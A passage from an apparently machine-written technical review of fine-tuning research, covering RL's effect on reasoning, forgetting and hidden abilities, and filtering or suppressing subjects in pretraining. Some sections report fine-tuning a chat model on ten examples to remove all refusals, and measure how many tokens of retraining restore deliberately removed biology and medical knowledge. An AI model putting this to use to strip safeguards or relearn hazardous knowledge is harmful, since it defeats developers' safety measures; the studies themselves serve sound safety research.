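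Another remedy is to sample more attempts per problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but a 40% chance in 512. *BroRL* (2025) tested this on a model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of RL. Another 134 hours of training with 16 attempts per problem left its mathematics score flat and slightly lowered its puzzle score, while training with 512 attempts led to steady gains.

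That model came from ProRL, NVIDIA's recipe for prolonged RL and the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. Its developers report that long training does enlarge the set of problems a model can solve. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), they argue that other researchers stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to find new methods. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a companion report from NVIDIA, describes training a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The developers kept a weak penalty for drifting from a reference model, but periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, so that it could drift further. The run took about 16,000 GPU hours. First-attempt scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8%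 on the logic puzzles.

These are gains on one attempt, so they can't settle whether the parent could have solved the same problems with more tries. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested that on 20 released RL models, including the second version of ProRL. He split each change in first-attempt score into three parts:

- **Finishing:** the model more often gives an answer before it runs out of tokens.
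- **Reliability:** the model is right more often when it finishes.
- **Reach:** the model solves problems that its parent got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

On physics problems, with each model run at its training token limit, finishing added an average of 1.7 points, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of Yang's four test sets. For ProRL's model, the whole gain in physics came from finishing. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and only 3.5% of these successes (about five) held up when he sampled again or read the solutions.

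Counting a problem as unsolved after only eight failed attempts should make new abilities easier to find, so the tiny figure for reach is strong evidence that reach is small. However, Yang's main physics set contained only problems that a similar parent model could sometimes solve, which left less room for reach, although a check on 671 unfiltered problems supported the result. More importantly, Yang tested only mathematics and physics. ProRL's largest gains were on logic puzzles, where a parent model may be more likely to lack the method.

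Other studies from 2026 mostly agree that RL on mathematics draws out abilities the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right after it, and found that the original model could solve all 29 when given 64 attempts. A much longer RL run raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the paper accepts that sustained training may add some reasoning. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RL to a model with a trillion weights. Its pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, rose early in training and then levelled off, while its first-attempt score kept climbing. The paper's explanation is that RL first found patterns that had lain dormant since pretraining and then made them reliable. Even the early rise in pass@1024 may therefore come from abilities that the model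 already had but very rarely showed.

Lists of problems that only the trained model can solve can overstate its ability. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) picked out eight problems that a parent model and its RL version both failed in all 16 attempts, but that a third model solved at least once. The third model's success rate on them was 9.4% in the first 16 attempts and 3.6% in 256. Some of its early successes were luck, and choosing the problems by those successes inflated the first figure.

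Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the parent model couldn't solve the problem even with unlimited attempts. Hardly anything would qualify, so Li and Liu prefer a practical limit on attempts. With a limit of a few hundred or a thousand, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues for mathematics, physics and programming, where the usual RL runs mostly make rare solutions common. It is still unclear whether long runs on unfamiliar kinds of task do more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, also found in its own experiments that RL mostly sharpened existing behaviour, but it warns that this describes only the recipes its developers tried, which didn't include prolonged RL.

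The distinction may matter less to the model's users than one might expect from the dispute, because an ability that appears once in 1,000 attempts is usually of little use until RL makes it reliable.

### Learning new facts

A missing fact is a different problem from a rare skill, because no amount of sampling will reliably produce a name or date the model has never seen. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how well SFT can supply such facts. They first questioned a Google model repeatedly to find out which facts it already knew, then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown ones. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before. Stopping training early avoided most of this harm but left most of the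 unknown facts unlearned.

One possible explanation is that a model trained to give answers it has no basis for learns to do this in general, as well as learning the facts. If this is right, a short question-and-answer dataset is a poor way to teach a subject, even when every answer in it is true.

RL doesn't seem to be a good substitute. In a small experiment, Yang trained a model with 8 billion weights on physics problems it almost never solved, and supplied the missing physical set-up in five ways, such as a hint or a teacher's derivation. The extra information changed the model during training, but he could not show any improvement over ordinary RL on new problems.

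### Token budgets for continued pretraining

Developers who want a model to know a subject in depth usually turn to continued pretraining, which uses text on another scale:

- **Code:** Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and then made Code Llama by training it on another 500 billion, mostly code.
- **Mathematics:** Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens and used more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text to turn it into Qwen2.5-Math.
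- **Medicine:** Meditron, a medical version of Llama 2, used about 48 billion tokens, largely from medical papers.
- **Less common languages:** The Sailor models, which cover Southeast Asian languages such as Thai and Lao, added 200 to 400 billion tokens to Qwen1.5. Part of this was English and Chinese.

These figures show how much training developers chose to do, and less might have achieved much of the same result. The amount of available text also limits the figures, since the internet has far more code than Lao text.

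The single problem worked so well on Qwen2.5-Math largely because the model had already trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics. Wang and colleagues also trained the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacks those tokens, on the sail problem. Its MATH-500 score rose from 3.2% to 43.6%, while the mathematics version reached 72.8%. RL on 1,209 problems narrowed the gap but didn't close it, with the ordinary model reaching 57.2% and the mathematics version 73.6%.

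### Known amounts of retraining

The table compares the new training text with the parent model's own training data, counting each example once even if it was repeated in training. The shares are estimates from published token counts. For s1 and LIMO, they are upper limits based on the number of solutions and a generous length for each. For the single problem, the share is based on the model's own attempts, each counted at the maximum length. The last column is a judgement from the evidence above. For continued pretraining, "acquisition" means that most of the gain probably comes from new knowledge, although every parent already had some knowledge of the domain.

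| Parent model | New ability | Data used | Share of parent's training data | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | Answering as an assistant | 1,000 examples | 0.00005% | Elicitation |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Competition mathematics (s1) | 1,000 solutions | Under 0.0001% | Elicitation |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Competition mathematics (LIMO) | 817 solutions | Under 0.0001% | Elicitation |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Higher mathematics scores | 1 problem, about 2 million attempts | Up to 0.03% | Elicitation |
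| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Logic puzzles, through prolonged RL | About 136,000 problems in five subjects | Unknown | Disputed |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Long reasoning copied from DeepSeek-R1 | About 800,000 examples | Unknown | Acquisition, by the pass@k test |
| Llama 2 | Medicine (Meditron) | 48 billion tokens | 2.4% | Acquisition |
| Qwen2.5 | Mathematics (Qwen2.5-Math) | Over 1 trillion tokens | About 6% | Acquisition |
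| Qwen1.5 | Southeast Asian languages (Sailor) | 200–400 billion tokens | About 7–13% | Acquisition |
| Llama 2 | Code (Code Llama) | 500 billion tokens | 25% | Acquisition |

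## Off-topic tests: when a fine-tuned model fails outside its subject

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models, one from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen, to estimate the carbohydrate, fat, protein and energy in a meal from a description. The models became much better at this, but they also began to treat almost any input as a meal, which explains the carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!" mentioned earlier. The parent model treats the greeting as unrelated to food.

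A lower score may mean that an ability is hidden rather than lost. In several experiments, the ability was still in the weights, and more training or a small correction brought it back.

### How common off-topic failures are

All three nutrition models were trained using SFT on all their weights, with ten passes through the same 40,000 English meal descriptions. Their average error on new English meals fell from 35.3 to 16.4. Tang and colleagues then replaced the meal description in the prompt with unrelated requests. The parent models recognised 98.8% of these as unrelated to food, but the fine-tuned models recognised only 22.6%. When the meal description was in another language, the parent models replied in that language 77.3% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the fine-tuned models.

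The prompt told the models to flag anything unrelated to food and to reply in the language of the description. The same instructions appeared in training, but every training example described a meal in English, so a model could get every example right without following either one.

A program marked the replies crudely, counting each one as correct unless it contained a phrase such as "contributes about", which the models use when they list nutrients in English. Some replies that passed were probably wrong in other ways, for the parents as well as the fine-tuned models. But a reply to a greeting that says how much each ingredient "contributes" is clearly a failure, so the large drop is real.

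Tang and colleagues also tested 16 public models fine-tuned for mathematics or coding. Across all 19 pairs of parent and fine-tuned model, general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points over 11 equally weighted measures. The two nutrition measures each fell by about 75 points, and without them the average fall is 23.7 points. Eleven models trained with RL lost only 0.2 points on average in instruction following, which fits earlier evidence that RL usually does less damage than SFT.

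Some of these measures test habits more than abilities. On a multilingual mathematics test, the program checked only whether a model introduced its answer with the word for "answer" in the right language. The mathematics models' score fell from 90.6% to 50.2%, but they may have been just as good at solving the problems. On CoQA, the test of questions in a dialogue, another language model marked the answers and could accept a correct one in an unexpected format. The coding models' average still fell from 95.9% to 62.2%, so strict marking can't explain all the drops.

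A fine-tuned model can also answer a question in its subject correctly but fail to follow the formatting instructions. One problem asked for the remainder of a polynomial division, with the whole answer in lower-case letters. The parent model kept to lower case but made an arithmetic mistake. The fine-tuned model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but used a capital R. On a set of such problems, mathematical accuracy rose from 40.6% to 65.0% after fine-tuning, while the share of answers that followed all the formatting rules fell from 50.1% to 21.3%.

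Off-topic scores can also rise after fine-tuning. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks each, such as medical questions and reading comprehension, and ran nine other tests on each of the 14 resulting models. Of the 126 scores, 55 rose by at least three points, 30 fell by at least three, and 41 changed by less than three. Yet 13 of the 14 models had a severe drop on at least one test, so the damage may be concentrated in a few abilities.

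### Three causes of failure

A model may fail on an off-topic question because it never learned the ability the question requires. It may have learned the ability and then lost it because fine-tuning overwrote the weights that stored it. Or the ability may be hidden, meaning that it is still in the weights but the model doesn't use it.

Testing the parent model shows whether the ability existed before fine-tuning. Researchers can find out whether fine-tuning overwrote the ability or hid it by retraining the fine-tuned model on half of the old questions and testing it on the other half. This works best for facts that can't be worked out from one another. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help a model guess another's, so if it correctly answers the half it wasn't retrained on, it must have kept those facts.

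| Cause of failure | Parent's score | Fine-tuned model's score | Score on the other half after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Low | Low | Low |
| Overwritten | High | Low | Low |
| Hidden | High | Low | High |

The test is less conclusive for skills, because training on half of a set of arithmetic problems might teach a model arithmetic from scratch. A better test would compare how many examples the fine-tuned model needs with how many a model that never had the skill needs.

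Some forgetting seems unavoidable when a model is too small for everything it has to learn. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) traces forgetting to changes in how a model predicts the kind of text it saw in pretraining. Discouraging these changes greatly reduced forgetting, even when the model itself generated the text used to do so. But learning without forgetting also required enough capacity. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, so they don't show when a large model would run out of capacity.

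According to *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan reported in 2024 that a different prompt can restore abilities a model seems to have lost. A prompt doesn't change any weights, so an ability that returns this way must have been hidden rather than overwritten.

When a new prompt fails, the model may have lost the ability, or the prompt may be too weak to bring it back. Tang and colleagues gave the nutrition models their own first answers, told them to correct any obvious errors, and asked them to try again. The models recognised only 17.9% of the unrelated requests and used the right language 1.3% of the time, slightly worse than before.

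### Retraining on half of the old facts

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran the retraining test on invented facts so they could be sure what the model knew. They pretrained a model on short biographies of 100,000 made-up people, with six facts about each, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They then taught it to answer questions about these people, and it reached nearly 100% accuracy. Finally, they trained it on 20,000 new people.

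Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell to about 10%. It seems unlikely that so little training could erase so many facts. Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training and retrained each on half of the original questions for one pass. On the other half, the copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. Without this retraining, accuracy on the original people recovered only to about 20%.

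Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. The recovery is more convincing because it was measured more strictly than the fall. The 96% is the share of answers that were entirely correct, while the 10% is the share whose first token was correct.

The retraining used half of the questions, or about 300,000 if they covered all six facts about each person. The experiment is strong evidence that the facts survived, but it doesn't show that a few examples would be enough to bring them back.

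In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama 2 chat model on just ten examples designed to make it obey any request. Its rate of resisting harmful requests fell from 100% to zero, and training on ten refusals raised it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than the birthday experiment, because refusing is a simple behaviour that ten examples might be enough to teach again, whereas training on other people's birthdays could not teach a model the ones it had lost.

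If the early steps mostly hide old facts, blocking some of the changes they make should help. Zheng and colleagues found that the layers nearest the input contributed heavily to the drop in accuracy on the old task. Freezing these layers during the new training raised final accuracy on that task from 11% to 44%, while the best of the other methods they tried reached 22%. The model could reach 96% after retraining, so freezing protected access to only some of the facts.

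### How a shared shift hides facts

Palit and colleagues explain how a model can stop recalling facts it still stores. They began with a simple network that connects questions to answers, then looked for the same process in language models. Suppose a model has learned that some people live in Boston or Lima, and fine-tuning then teaches it about new people who all live in Cairo or Oslo.

The network represents each question as a list of numbers, called a key. Questions about where someone lives have much in common, so each key combines a shared part with a part specific to the person:

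kᵢ = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × eᵢ

Here μ is the shared part, eᵢ is the part specific to fact i, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. The network turns the key into a hidden state, an internal list of numbers from which it calculates the probability of each answer.

At the start of fine-tuning, the model makes a similar error on every new person, because it gives Cairo and Oslo too little probability. Training corrects this error by changing weights that all the questions use. The hidden state hₐ of an old fact therefore moves too, at a rate of approximately:

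dhₐ/dt ≈ −α × δ

In this formula, δ is the average gradient of the loss on the new facts with respect to their hidden states. It is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states shift in the same direction. This makes Cairo and Oslo more likely as answers to every question, including questions about people in Boston. The model now gives the wrong city for a person from the old facts, but if it had to choose between Boston and Lima, it would usually still choose correctly.

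Like most language models, the network also rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, a step called normalisation. As the shared shift grows, less of that length is left for the part that identifies the person. If the shift is s units long and at right angles to an individual part of σ units, the individual part's share of the length is:

σ / √(s² + σ²)

The share is 71% when the two are equally long and 32% when the shift is three times as long. The old answers become even harder to pick out.

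The shift helps only while the model is learning which group of cities to choose from. To tell the new people in Cairo from those in Oslo, the model needs the individual parts that the shift has compressed. Further training on the new people therefore shrinks the shift, and many of the old answers come back even though the model never sees them again. The old answers stay hidden for a while because the model learns individual facts slowly. In a typical simulation, with 128 new facts and α at 0.5, the errors that all the facts share have 64 times the weight of any single fact's own error.

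Learning each new fact also makes its own small change to the model. The change affects an old fact more if the new and old facts happen to have similar keys, so these changes push different old facts in different directions. Later training doesn't reverse the changes, so they add up and slowly erase the old facts one by one.

### Tests of the explanation

Palit and colleagues tested this in a small transformer, which they trained first on facts about 4,000 invented people and then on facts about 500 new ones. When all the new answers came from a group of answers that had never applied to half of the original people, the model's recall of that half collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both groups, the errors had much less in common, and recall declined slowly without collapsing.

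They also calculated how much the model's score for each possible answer had changed on average across the old facts. Subtracting this shared change removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Keeping only the shared change still produced a collapse and recovery, although the collapse was shallower. These interventions are good evidence that the shared change causes the collapse, at least in this model.

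The explanation also partly held in OLMo 2 1B, an open model pretrained on ordinary text. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 facts the model could already recall and fine-tuned it on one of two sets of new facts. The first set randomly assigned real employers, cities and languages to invented people. With this set, the old facts became inaccessible, then returned, then slowly faded. With the second set, which named the manufacturers of real products, recall of the old facts never recovered.

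The likely reason is that a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer. A car probably comes from a carmaker, so the shared shift keeps helping the model even after it has learned which group of answers to use, and training doesn't push the model to undo it. Most useful fine-tuning data contains patterns like this, so training for longer may not bring hidden abilities back.

But most of the old facts were still there. Palit and colleagues split the change in each weight matrix into simple patterns and removed the largest one. This restored most of the old facts that training on the products had hidden, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model worse at recalling new facts. But once the model had learned some of the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when its accuracy on new facts was the same,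 so the edit did more than reverse the training.

Higher learning rates made the collapse worse. Smaller learning rates avoid much of the damage from SFT, as described earlier, so some of that damage may be the model losing access to knowledge rather than losing the knowledge itself.

This work tested only the recall of single facts, mostly invented ones, in one pretrained model with about a billion weights. The two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, so the clue from the product type may not fully explain the different results. It's plausible that something similar happened to the nutrition models, because all their training answers had the same form, but writing in the user's language is not a stored fact and might be affected differently.

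Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, counts forgetting as true if a model's average internal state on the old task has moved by more than a fixed amount. This rule could classify hidden facts as lost, because in the experiments by Palit and colleagues the average state moved a long way while the facts survived.

### Repairs with and without the parent

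The simplest remedy is to keep the parent and use both models. In Tang and colleagues' method, the fine-tuned model answers first. The parent then receives the question and that answer, with instructions to rely on the answer unless it contains a clear error, and writes the final reply. The method doesn't require retraining either model or having access to its weights.

On the nutrition tests, this combination recognised 98.0% of unrelated requests and used the right language 73.7% of the time, close to the parents' scores. Its average error on English meals was 18.4, compared with 16.4 for the fine-tuned models and 35.3 for the parents. When the parents received their own first answer instead, the error was 36.6, so the improvement came from the fine-tuned models' answers and not from a second attempt.

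The combination can also do better than choosing between the two models. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, one parent model got both the answer and the format right 17.4% of the time, and its fine-tuned version did so 13.3% of the time. Always choosing the better of their two replies would have given 22.6%, but the combination reached 28.3%.

The method has a weakness when the fine-tuned model's answer is harmful, because the parent is told to trust that answer and mostly does. Tang and colleagues tested it with models already altered to stop refusing dangerous requests. The parents gave harmful answers to 17.4% of such requests, the altered models to 71.1%, and the combination to 62.3%.

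The parent model writes the final reply, so this recovery would be just as large if the fine-tuned model had lost every language except English. The recovery therefore doesn't show that the lost abilities survive inside the fine-tuned model.

Repairs that use the parent's weights can also undo some of the gains from fine-tuning. Like Palit and colleagues, Abro and Tahir subtract the parent's weights from the fine-tuned ones and split each matrix of differences into simple patterns. They keep the largest patterns and discard the rest, which they regard mainly as noise from training. In their tests, this repaired 80.9% of the damage and preserved 97.3% of the score on the new task, but it kept 73.1% of the gains on other tests.

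Moving a model far enough back towards its parent is bound to repair some of the damage, so the retained gains are more impressive than the repair. Simply blending the two sets of weights repaired nearly as much of the damage (76.3%) but kept only 55.8% of the gains. The results suggest that a model can learn the new task while avoiding much of the damage. But the restored abilities could have come from the parent's weights, so the results don't show that the fine-tuned weights still held them.

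The two edits seem to contradict each other, because Palit and colleagues restore old facts by removing the largest pattern, while Abro and Tahir keep the largest patterns and remove the small ones. The first edit may undo a shared shift, and the second may undo part of the slow erosion. The experiments also differ in what the models learned and which abilities were tested. Trying both edits on the same models would help check this explanation.

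A repair that leaves the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged gives better evidence that skills can survive. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a side network about 0.13% of the main model's size. It takes the main model's internal states as input and adjusts the last one before the model answers. A separate network, trained on other fine-tuned models, generates the repair, so the model being repaired needs no further training.

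In one case, a Qwen model had trained on SNIPS-7, a set of requests to a voice assistant. Its scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 39.3 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 1.8 | 36.0 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 63.8 | 0.0 | 23.2 |

A network with fewer than 10 million weights could hardly solve these mathematics problems alone, so most of the mathematical ability must have remained in the larger model. The repair was less complete for programming and for a Llama model trained on the same requests, whose mathematics score fell from 19.9% to zero and recovered only to 9.4%.

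There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the fine-tuning used LoRA, which left the parent's original weights intact, and full fine-tuning might destroy more. Second, the repair networks learned from labelled general examples, which may have taught them something new. On some other tests, the repaired models scored well above their parents, so the repair must sometimes do more than restore what was lost.

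### Zero scores in robot models

Developers often build robot models by training a model that answers questions about images to control a robot. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), a Qwen model trained only on robot movements fell from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about what an image shows. The paper says that the robot training overwrote the features the model needs to answer questions, but researchers can also interpret this kind of failure in the opposite way.

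*ChatVLA* (2025) describes a similar model that scored zero on every question-answering test and only "murmured" when asked something. The paper calls this spurious forgetting, which implies that the model still has the knowledge.

The near-zero score in *TwinBrainVLA* doesn't show whether the model could still recognise the objects in the pictures. Like the HaluEval scores earlier, it is far below what guessing would give, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The retraining test would help here too. For example, researchers could teach the model to say "yes" and "no" again using images of some objects, then test it on others.

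In *ChatVLA*, adding ordinary questions about images to the robot training reduced the loss of question-answering ability more than the other two kinds of training did, but made the robot much worse at its tasks. In *TwinBrainVLA*, training on equal amounts of robot data and image questions did not prevent the loss. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) avoids further training by merging the weights of the robot model with those of its parent. If this works, it would show that the two sets of abilities can coexist, but the restored ability could again come from the parent.

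### What a failure reveals about ability

An off-topic failure is good evidence of how a model will behave for its users. Someone who asks the nutrition model for help in Spanish gets an answer in English, whether fine-tuning erased the model's ability to use Spanish or only suppressed it.

Failing an off-topic test is weak evidence about what the model could do after a small change. If the parent had the ability, the fine-tuned model may still have it, and restoring it may take far less work than teaching it would. If retraining on unrelated facts brings the ability back, that can show this convincingly. A failed attempt proves less, because another method might work. In OLMo 2, further training on the products never brought the old facts back, but removing one pattern from each weight change restored most of them.

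A model that was narrow from the start, such as one trained only on protein sequences, would also fail a question about the French Revolution, but it would have no knowledge of history to restore and no base model that had any. Retraining it on half of a set of history questions might teach it the format of an answer, but not the dates and names needed for the other half, which would have to come from new training data.

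To judge how far a narrow model is from a wider ability, one therefore needs to know what its parent model could do and whether anyone has since deliberately removed that knowledge.

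## Removal experiments: how much training brings a missing subject back

Removal experiments are the most direct way to measure how much retraining a missing subject takes. Researchers train two models from scratch with the same design and the same amount of text, but leave one subject out of one model's training data. They then train that model on the missing subject and count the tokens it needs to catch up with the other. Outsiders don't know exactly what most released models were pretrained on, so when one of those models improves quickly, the gain may come from knowledge it already had. In a removal experiment, the researchers know what they left out, apart from whatever their filters missed.

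The retraining needed ranges from about a hundred thousand tokens to more than 300 million, in large part because researchers defined catching up differently. A model can soon learn to predict the text of medical papers as well as a model that saw medicine in pretraining, and still be much worse at answering medical questions.

### Removal before, during and after pretraining

Filtering removes text about a subject before pretraining, so the model has little chance to learn it. Unlearning changes a finished model's weights to suppress its ability in that subject. A developer can also suppress this ability during pretraining by regularly training the model to get worse at the subject while it learns everything else.

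Further training often quickly reverses suppression applied after pretraining, as it sometimes does with accidental forgetting. A model whose pretraining data was filtered to exclude the subject should take longer because it has to learn the subject for the first time.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering of pretraining data on models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack specialised biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon, and they tested for this knowledge indirectly, with questions on related but fairly harmless topics. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version sent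 some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which could restore them. Every version added less than 1% to the training compute.

On four-option multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%, so the filtered model did no better than guessing. Its average on four general tests was only half a point lower than the unfiltered model's.

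A low score could also mean that the filter had removed practice at answering such questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training models on about 36 million tokens of multiple-choice questions from other subjects. The unfiltered model and a filtered one both gained about two points, so the gap stayed the same. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores either, as it might have if the knowledge had only been hidden. But the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which shows that they could still read about biology but lacked the facts.

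In the main test, the researchers retrained the models on the missing subject with two passes through about 24,000 biology papers, a total of 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained resistant to relearning throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models treated with the post-training methods. However, the filtered model had only about eight points to regain on the multiple-choice questions and twelve on the harder version.

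O'Brien and colleagues warn that 300 million tokens isn't very many in absolute terms. It is about 0.06% of what the model saw in pretraining, and anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle may be finding good training text. The papers and test questions they used came from an earlier project that cost more than $200,000, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. It is still unknown how much the quality of that text affects relearning.

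### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence is about the unwanted subject. A model can learn from short passages, as GPT-2 did when it picked up basic French from the few words of French in some of its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give this example as a reason to filter individual tokens instead.

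They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. A classifier marked each medical token in the training text based on the words on both sides, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the model could still read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them.

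Token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same loss on medical text. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not do noticeably worse in science, technology or other subjects outside biology and medicine. Their written answers were often fluent but nonsensical, such as one model's description of bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

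Rathi and Radford also measure the effect as lost compute. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was 1/30. The effect is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain because the 1/7,000 figure seems to be extrapolated. They increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the size, and the largest model used only about 870 times as much as the smallest.

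This 7,000-fold figure describes how weak the model was in medicine before retraining, not how much training it takes to restore its medical ability. To measure the training needed, Rathi and Radford trained the models on medical papers until their loss matched the unfiltered model's. Among models with 1.8 billion weights, a document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as one that had undergone unlearning. A model that had been given medical tokens as context but not trained to predict them needed 3 times as many, and one that had never been given them needed 13 times as many. The model therefore seems to have learned something about medical words just from having them as context for other words.

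### Suppression during pretraining

Filtering only withholds a subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a developer could make the subject harder to learn later by using some of the removed text to train against it. They removed the most medical documents from a collection of educational web pages, up to 20% of all tokens, and pretrained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one step on the most medical of the removed documents, but in the opposite direction. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

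ordinary text: θ → θ − ηg

medical text: θ → θ + cηg

As before, θ is the weights, g the gradient and η the step size. The first step lowers the loss on ordinary text, and the second raises the loss on medical text. The constant c sets the suppression strength, and was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps added about 2% to the compute.

The researchers then trained each model on medical papers until it predicted unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the tokens this took, in millions:

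| Method | 113M weights | 224M weights | 521M weights | 1,030M weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the model with about a billion weights, suppression raised the number of tokens needed to relearn the subject from 0.10 million to 2.09 million, a factor of about 20. The factor was only 3 for the smallest model. Glarou and Jaggi say that these amounts are small in absolute terms, since even 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining data. They pretrained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between sizes.

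A model's initial score is a poor guide to how much training it needs to recover a subject. At 521 million weights, the model that had undergone unlearning and the one suppressed during pretraining did about equally badly on medical questions, but the suppressed model needed ten times as many tokens to match the unfiltered model on medical papers. When suppression began 60% of the way through pretraining, relearning at this size took 16 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when suppression ran from the start, but the later start also harmed performance in biology more.

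Token filtering required almost nine times as much retraining as document filtering in the experiments by Rathi and Radford, but only about twice as much in the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi's document filter was much stricter, which left less for a token filter to improve on. On test documents, the document filter caught 99% of the medical ones but removed an even larger number of non-medical ones. Glarou and Jaggi also applied unlearning to a model that was already filtered, which may be why unlearning needed more retraining than filtering alone in their experiment and less in Rathi and Radford's.

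### Why the amounts differ

When document filtering alone is used to remove a subject, the amounts of retraining needed to bring it back in *Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* differ by a factor of about 3,000. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report an amount between these two in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia without its biology articles, then retrained it on biology mixed with an equal amount of other text.

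| Experiment | Subject removed | Tokens of the subject in retraining | Share of pretraining tokens | State at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | Medicine | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Matched the unfiltered model's loss |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | Medicine | 2.09 million | 0.010% | Matched the unfiltered model's loss |
| Shilov and colleagues, filtering | Biology | 85 million | 2.3% | Matched the unfiltered model's loss |
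| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | Specialised biology | 305 million | 0.06% | Still resistant |

Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the loss on medical papers reached a target, while O'Brien and colleagues ran a fixed amount of training and watched the scores on biology questions. Their 305 million tokens is therefore the amount of training they tried and doesn't measure how much it takes to restore the subject.

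Loss on medical papers is also a much easier target than skill at medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured both in their models with 521 million weights. The table shows how much higher each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions was than the unfiltered model's, first before retraining and then when its loss on medical papers had caught up:

| Method | Before retraining | After matching the loss on papers |
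|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 5.33 | 2.32 |

After document filtering, the retrained model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, but it was slightly worse at medical questions than before retraining. Its loss on those questions was 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's, which means it gave each token of a correct answer only about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did. Part of this gap may come from a change of style, because training on long papers can make short answers less likely, and the loss on questions outside medicine also rose a little. But retraining on 0.12 million tokens clearly didn't restore the model's medical knowledge.

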